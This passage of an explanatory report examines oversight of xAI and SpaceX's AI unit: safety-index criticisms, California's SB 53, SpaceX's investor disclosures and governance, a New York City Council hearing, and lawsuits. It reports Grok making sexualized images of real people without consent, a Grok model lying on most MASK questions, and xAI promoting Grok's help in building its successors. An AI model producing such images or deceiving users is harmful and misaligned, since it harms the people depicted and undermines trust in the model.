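The panel saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". It also found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities, particularly the lack of data on whether Grok could do AI research. It considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure linked a failed test to a decision about release.

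The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind barely moved, and Meta's rose, so harsher grading in general does not explain xAI's fall. Of the eight companies in both editions, only DeepSeek lost more points. The index also supports Hedley's comparison, since xAI ranked below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in all six areas. The two judgments are not fully independent, though, because one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which signed the letter. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, so the panel had to rely on public evidence.

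That evidence ends on June 3, so the panel did not consider the new framework or the Grok 4.5 card. On paper, the framework addresses one of the panel's criticisms, because xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The card also contains the first results on AI research that the panel could have used. But the company presents Grok's ability to help build its successors as a selling point, under the heading "R&D Enablement", and the framework doesn't list it as a risk.

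### Which promises are now law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, turned several of the Seoul promises into legal duties on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. xAI's revenue is well above that level, and the company wrote its December framework to comply with the law.

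A large developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) adds that companies must update their frameworks every year and protect whistleblowers. The law also requires an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, so xAI must still provide one even though its new framework does not mention it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

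California mostly lets a company decide what goes in its framework. Lawmakers chose what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called a "very light-touch approach", after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, but the law does not set them or require them to be numerical.

This makes xAI's June rewrite more important than it would have been a year earlier. Under the December framework, California could have argued that releasing a Grok model that lied on 60 percent of MASK questions broke xAI's own rules and therefore the law. Now the state would probably have to prove that xAI was wrong to judge the risk acceptable, which is much harder.

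xAI published the Grok 4.5 card six days after releasing the model, which is the most likely breach so far. SB 53 required xAI to publish a summary of its risk assessments on the day of release if the model was trained with enough computing power to be covered, but the card does not disclose how much was used. xAI may also have published the required information elsewhere. The Guidelight letter and the evidence for the safety index both predate the release. Neither the letter, as WIRED reported it, nor the index's summary accuses xAI of breaking SB 53, and the attorneys general wrote about images rather than safety documents.

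Two more states will add duties on January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors would check whether xAI keeps the commitments in its framework, but the current version contains few specific ones.

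## Who can hold the merged company to account?

Musk controls the election of SpaceX's directors, so pressure over Grok has to come mainly from outside the company. So far, securities law has required SpaceX to disclose some of xAI's risks, and a city council has made it send a witness to a public hearing. Regulators and legislators have had less success changing what Grok does.

### What SpaceX had to tell investors

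Going public gave outsiders a new source of information about xAI. A company that sells shares in the United States must list the risks that could hurt its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Companies tend to list many risks, partly to protect themselves, so a warning does not mean they expect the problem to occur.

Reuters saw a draft of SpaceX's S-1 in April 2026. According to the Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX told investors that agencies around the world were "actively investigating" social media and the use of AI, including the spread of harmful content. The company acknowledged allegations that its AI products had produced nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized images of children. It said the inquiries could lead to lawsuits, liability and "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

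SpaceX also warned about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which loosen the limits on sexual and offensive content. It set aside $530 million for litigation, part of it for cases about Grok. Even the full amount is less than 1 percent of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

Reuters could not tell whether a regulator would shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. An earlier dispute in Brazil suggests that the rest of SpaceX is exposed too. In 2024 Musk refused an order from Brazil's Supreme Court to suspend X accounts. The court blocked X and froze the assets of SpaceX's Starlink service, and the government eventually seized $3.3 million from the two businesses, even though X and SpaceX were then separate companies with Musk in common. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* notes that SpaceX warned in the S-1 of similar seizures, "whether or not consistent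 with local and international law". Even if an American court treats SpaceX and xAI as legally separate, that separation may not protect SpaceX abroad.

### What SpaceX left out

On June 16, four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. SOC advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions, and it owned no SpaceX stock. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC found two omissions in the version of the S-1 filed on June 3: that most of xAI's co-founders had left, and that Musk had said he was rebuilding the company.

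SpaceX had told investors that it was making "changes in personnel" and reorganizing its AI business, which greatly understates the loss of seven co-founders in eight weeks. But Musk made his remark publicly and the press covered the departures widely, so SpaceX could argue that investors already knew.

SOC also asked whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for impairment. An impairment is a significant, unexpected fall in what an asset is worth to its owner. If a company lists a business in its accounts at $10 billion and finds that it is now worth $7 billion, it generally has to record a $3 billion loss. The departure of key staff can be a reason to test for impairment, and SOC said SpaceX had not disclosed whether it considered a test.

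This part of the complaint is weaker than it looks, because SpaceX's accounts probably never valued xAI at the $250 billion in the merger terms. SpaceX treated the merger as a deal between companies that Musk already controlled. In such deals, US accounting rules generally require the buyer to keep the old book values. xAI could therefore have lost much of that $250 billion value without SpaceX having to record a loss. A test would also measure only financial value, so it would be little help in judging whether xAI had enough people working on safety.

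The SEC declined to comment, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. The SEC can question a company about its filings, require it to correct them, and sue if they are misleading.

### Why shareholders have little power

SpaceX has two main classes of stock. Class A shares, which it sold to the public, carry one vote each, while Class B shares, held by Musk and other insiders, carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board on their own. They keep that right as long as any Class B share exists, according to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and the board from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors.

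Published figures for Musk's share of the votes differ. SpaceX left the percentage blank in its June 1 filing. A group of public pension officials put it at 79 percent in May, relying on press reports. The Council of Institutional Investors gave 85.1 percent before the offering and 88.4 percent after it, but noted that SpaceX had not disclosed anyone's voting power after the offering. An increase would need explanation, since selling new shares usually dilutes the existing owners' votes. The exact figure makes little practical difference, because SpaceX confirmed that Musk would have enough votes to decide anything that needs shareholder approval.

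Because Musk has most of the votes, SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. It can therefore operate without a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and director nominations. SpaceX said it intended to use these exemptions. Musk is also chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, so he leads both the management and the board that supervises it.

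More independent directors would not guarantee attention to AI safety. The exchange's committee rules concern audits, pay and nominations, as did the Council's recommendations. But independent directors would at least be freer to ask Musk whether a Grok model was ready for release.

The Council's letter also describes the rules that SpaceX proposed for shareholders who object to how it is run:

| What a shareholder might try | What stands in the way |
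|---|---|
| Remove Musk from the board or his posts | Only Class B holders can do it, and Musk has most of the Class B shares |
| Put a proposal to a shareholder vote | Must hold 3 percent of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of 67 percent of the votes |
| Sue directors on the company's behalf | Must own 3 percent of the company |
| Sue SpaceX for misleading investors | Must go to the Texas Business Court or, failing that, to private arbitration, with no jury and no class action |

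Musk holds more than a third of the votes, so nobody can reach the 67 percent required by the rule on proposals without asking him for his votes.

The limit on derivative suits probably matters most for safety. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually accusing its directors of harming it, and any damages go to the company. Boeing's shareholders brought one over the board's oversight of safety after two 737 Max crashes, and insurers paid $237.5 million in 2021 to settle it. In principle, a SpaceX shareholder could make a similar claim if directors ignored warnings about Grok and this harmed the company.

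Very few SpaceX shareholders could bring that case. The company was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed, so the 3 percent threshold was about $53 billion, or roughly 70 percent of the stock it sold in the offering. The pension officials who wrote in May managed more than $1 trillion in total, and they would have had to put about 5 percent of that into SpaceX to reach the threshold together. They thought that probably only Musk could meet it. A large early investor might also qualify, but an ordinary fund could not.

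Arbitration makes the remaining claims less useful. A private arbitrator replaces the judge, and the grounds for appeal are narrow. The ban on class actions means an investor who lost $2,000 would have to pursue the claim alone, which would rarely be worth the cost. Until 2025 the SEC did not allow companies to go public with an arbitration clause like this.

Anyone who wants to sue over the omissions that SOC described also faces a timing problem. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives investors a strong claim when a registration statement leaves out something material, but they must show that their shares came from that offering. Showing this becomes practically impossible once insiders start selling older shares on the same exchange. Companies usually make insiders wait 180 days before selling. Musk agreed to wait 366, but SpaceX planned to let many other holders start selling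 soon after its second-quarter results. People who bought SpaceX shares on the market this autumn therefore probably cannot use Section 11.

### What the pension funds wanted

The first major objection came in May, before the S-1 was public. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, called the reported plans the most favorable to management ever brought to US public markets at that scale. Mark Levine and Thomas DiNapoli are the comptrollers, or chief financial officers, of New York City and New York State, and Marcie Frost runs CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund. They asked SpaceX to:

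- give every share one vote, or end the extra votes within seven years
- stop requiring Musk's consent for his own removal
- appoint a mostly independent board and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair
- drop mandatory arbitration
- drop the 3 percent threshold for derivative suits
- let independent directors and outside shareholders approve major deals with Musk's other companies.

The Council of Institutional Investors made similar requests in a June 9 letter, with Levine and DiNapoli among the co-signers. The council still objected to the voting structure, the removal rule, the arbitration clause and the 3 percent threshold, so SpaceX had evidently kept them after the first letter. SpaceX went public on June 12.

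Both letters are about shareholders' rights and money. Unlike the Guidelight coalition's letter in May, neither asks SpaceX to test Grok, hire safety staff or publish a better safety framework. The changes they request could still have helped indirectly, by giving investors worried about Grok a way to act. The last request is the most relevant to xAI, because SpaceX bought the company from Musk without a vote of public shareholders.

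Levine and colleagues also described a reported pay award that could give Musk up to 200 million more Class B shares. He would receive them only if SpaceX reached a value of $7.5 trillion and established a colony of a million people on Mars. Up to 60.4 million more would depend on other valuation targets and on running data centers in space. None of the conditions they described concerned the safety of SpaceX's AI.

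Large pension funds cannot easily sell their SpaceX shares either. Much of their money tracks stock indexes, so once an index includes SpaceX, they have to hold it.

SpaceX justifies concentrated control partly by citing Musk's importance. In the S-1, it called him the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success" and warned that losing him could disrupt its plans. It also defended the protections in Texas law, which it expected to discourage "coercive takeover practices" and make would-be buyers negotiate with the board.

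The Council accepted that founder-led companies can create a great deal of value. A secure founder could also be good for safety, since he could delay a profitable model without fear that investors would replace him. But that benefit depends entirely on his judgment, and shareholders have almost no remedy if his judgment is poor.

### SpaceX before the New York City Council

The New York City Council got further than the investors in making SpaceX answer questions. On September 28 it subpoenaed Musk, or another representative of the AI unit, to testify on October 5. Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, reported that this was Speaker Julie Menin's first use of the subpoena power. The council's *Press Releases* describe it as the council's first recorded subpoena against a private actor. They also say the council issued it after SpaceX missed the hearing,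 but Tissera's report appeared a week before the hearing.

SpaceX did not appear on October 5. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did, though Menin said the first three had agreed only under threat of subpoena. SpaceX agreed to testify after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting.

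On October 16 Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs, testified for SpaceX by video. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also sent policy specialists, while Anthropic had sent the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

Castillo Madrid's testimony revealed little about safety staff or testing. Menin said she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and asked how this was possible under Grok's "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026). Her answer implies that xAI has a safety team again, or still has one. But neither that article nor BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that she gave the team's size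 or described how xAI tests Grok before release.

Devin Kim, a former engineer who is suing xAI and SpaceX, gave the only staffing figure. He testified that three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training during his time there. The Washington Post reported a similar number, two or three people, for most of 2025. Kim left in September 2025, so his figure doesn't cover the team today.

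Kim also repeated his claim that he had warned about weapons, and said his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) relays this from the local broadcaster PIX11. According to Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026), a Spanish-language wire report, Kim told the council that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable.

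Castillo Madrid said under oath that she did not know about Kim's firing or his allegations, so the council did not get an answer. Menin told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. Her denial is surprising, because Kim had sued four months earlier and was a witness at the same hearing. But Menin offered no proof in the published accounts, and SpaceX may have sent someone who knew little about the subject.

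Menin's test of Grok is better evidence. Grok was apparently still making sexualized images of real people nine months after X restricted them. It is unclear from the accounts whether she used X or Grok's separate app, which the restrictions did not cover.

The council can pass local laws and, with a court's help, make companies testify. It is considering one bill that would ban unauthorized AI depictions of elected officials and another that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties paid by AI companies that break the law. The whistleblower bill could encourage people like Kim to come forward, but only where a law covers what they report. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, promised follow-up letters and more legislation.

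### Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

Governments investigating Grok's images have more power than the council because they can impose penalties or restrict the service. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation in February, and in late April others were still under way in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California. French prosecutors were looking into alleged manipulation of X's algorithms, fraudulent extraction of data and complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. They summoned Musk for questioning in April, but he did not appear.

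Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, but the allegations also cover images of minors in underwear or sexual poses. Reuters found in February that Grok would still make sexualized images of real people even when told that they did not consent, and NBC News found in April that it was still posting such images publicly. The scrutiny seems to have reduced the number of these images but not stopped them.

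xAI has also fought back in court. In July it sued Minnesota over the state's law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. Meanwhile, lawsuits from people shown in Grok's images are accumulating. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, told the New York council about her own legal dispute with the company, over explicit images and videos that Grok allegedly made of her. Such cases can win compensation for victims, and they can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may show who knew about a problem and when.

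The US government could also apply pressure as a customer, since it provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue. But it may be less willing to interrupt Grok because the military uses it. In October, Bot Mutiny reported, xAI told a federal appeals court that the military relied on Grok for "targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". xAI was asking the court to pause a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over the gas turbines that power its computers. The lawsuit isn't about Grok's safety, but xAI could use the same argument against any order that threatened to take Grok offline.

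In the newest and most ambitious case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. A win would restrain xAI far more than anything shareholders or the city council could do. But a win is unlikely, because a judge would have to halt the most advanced work of five companies under a general business law.
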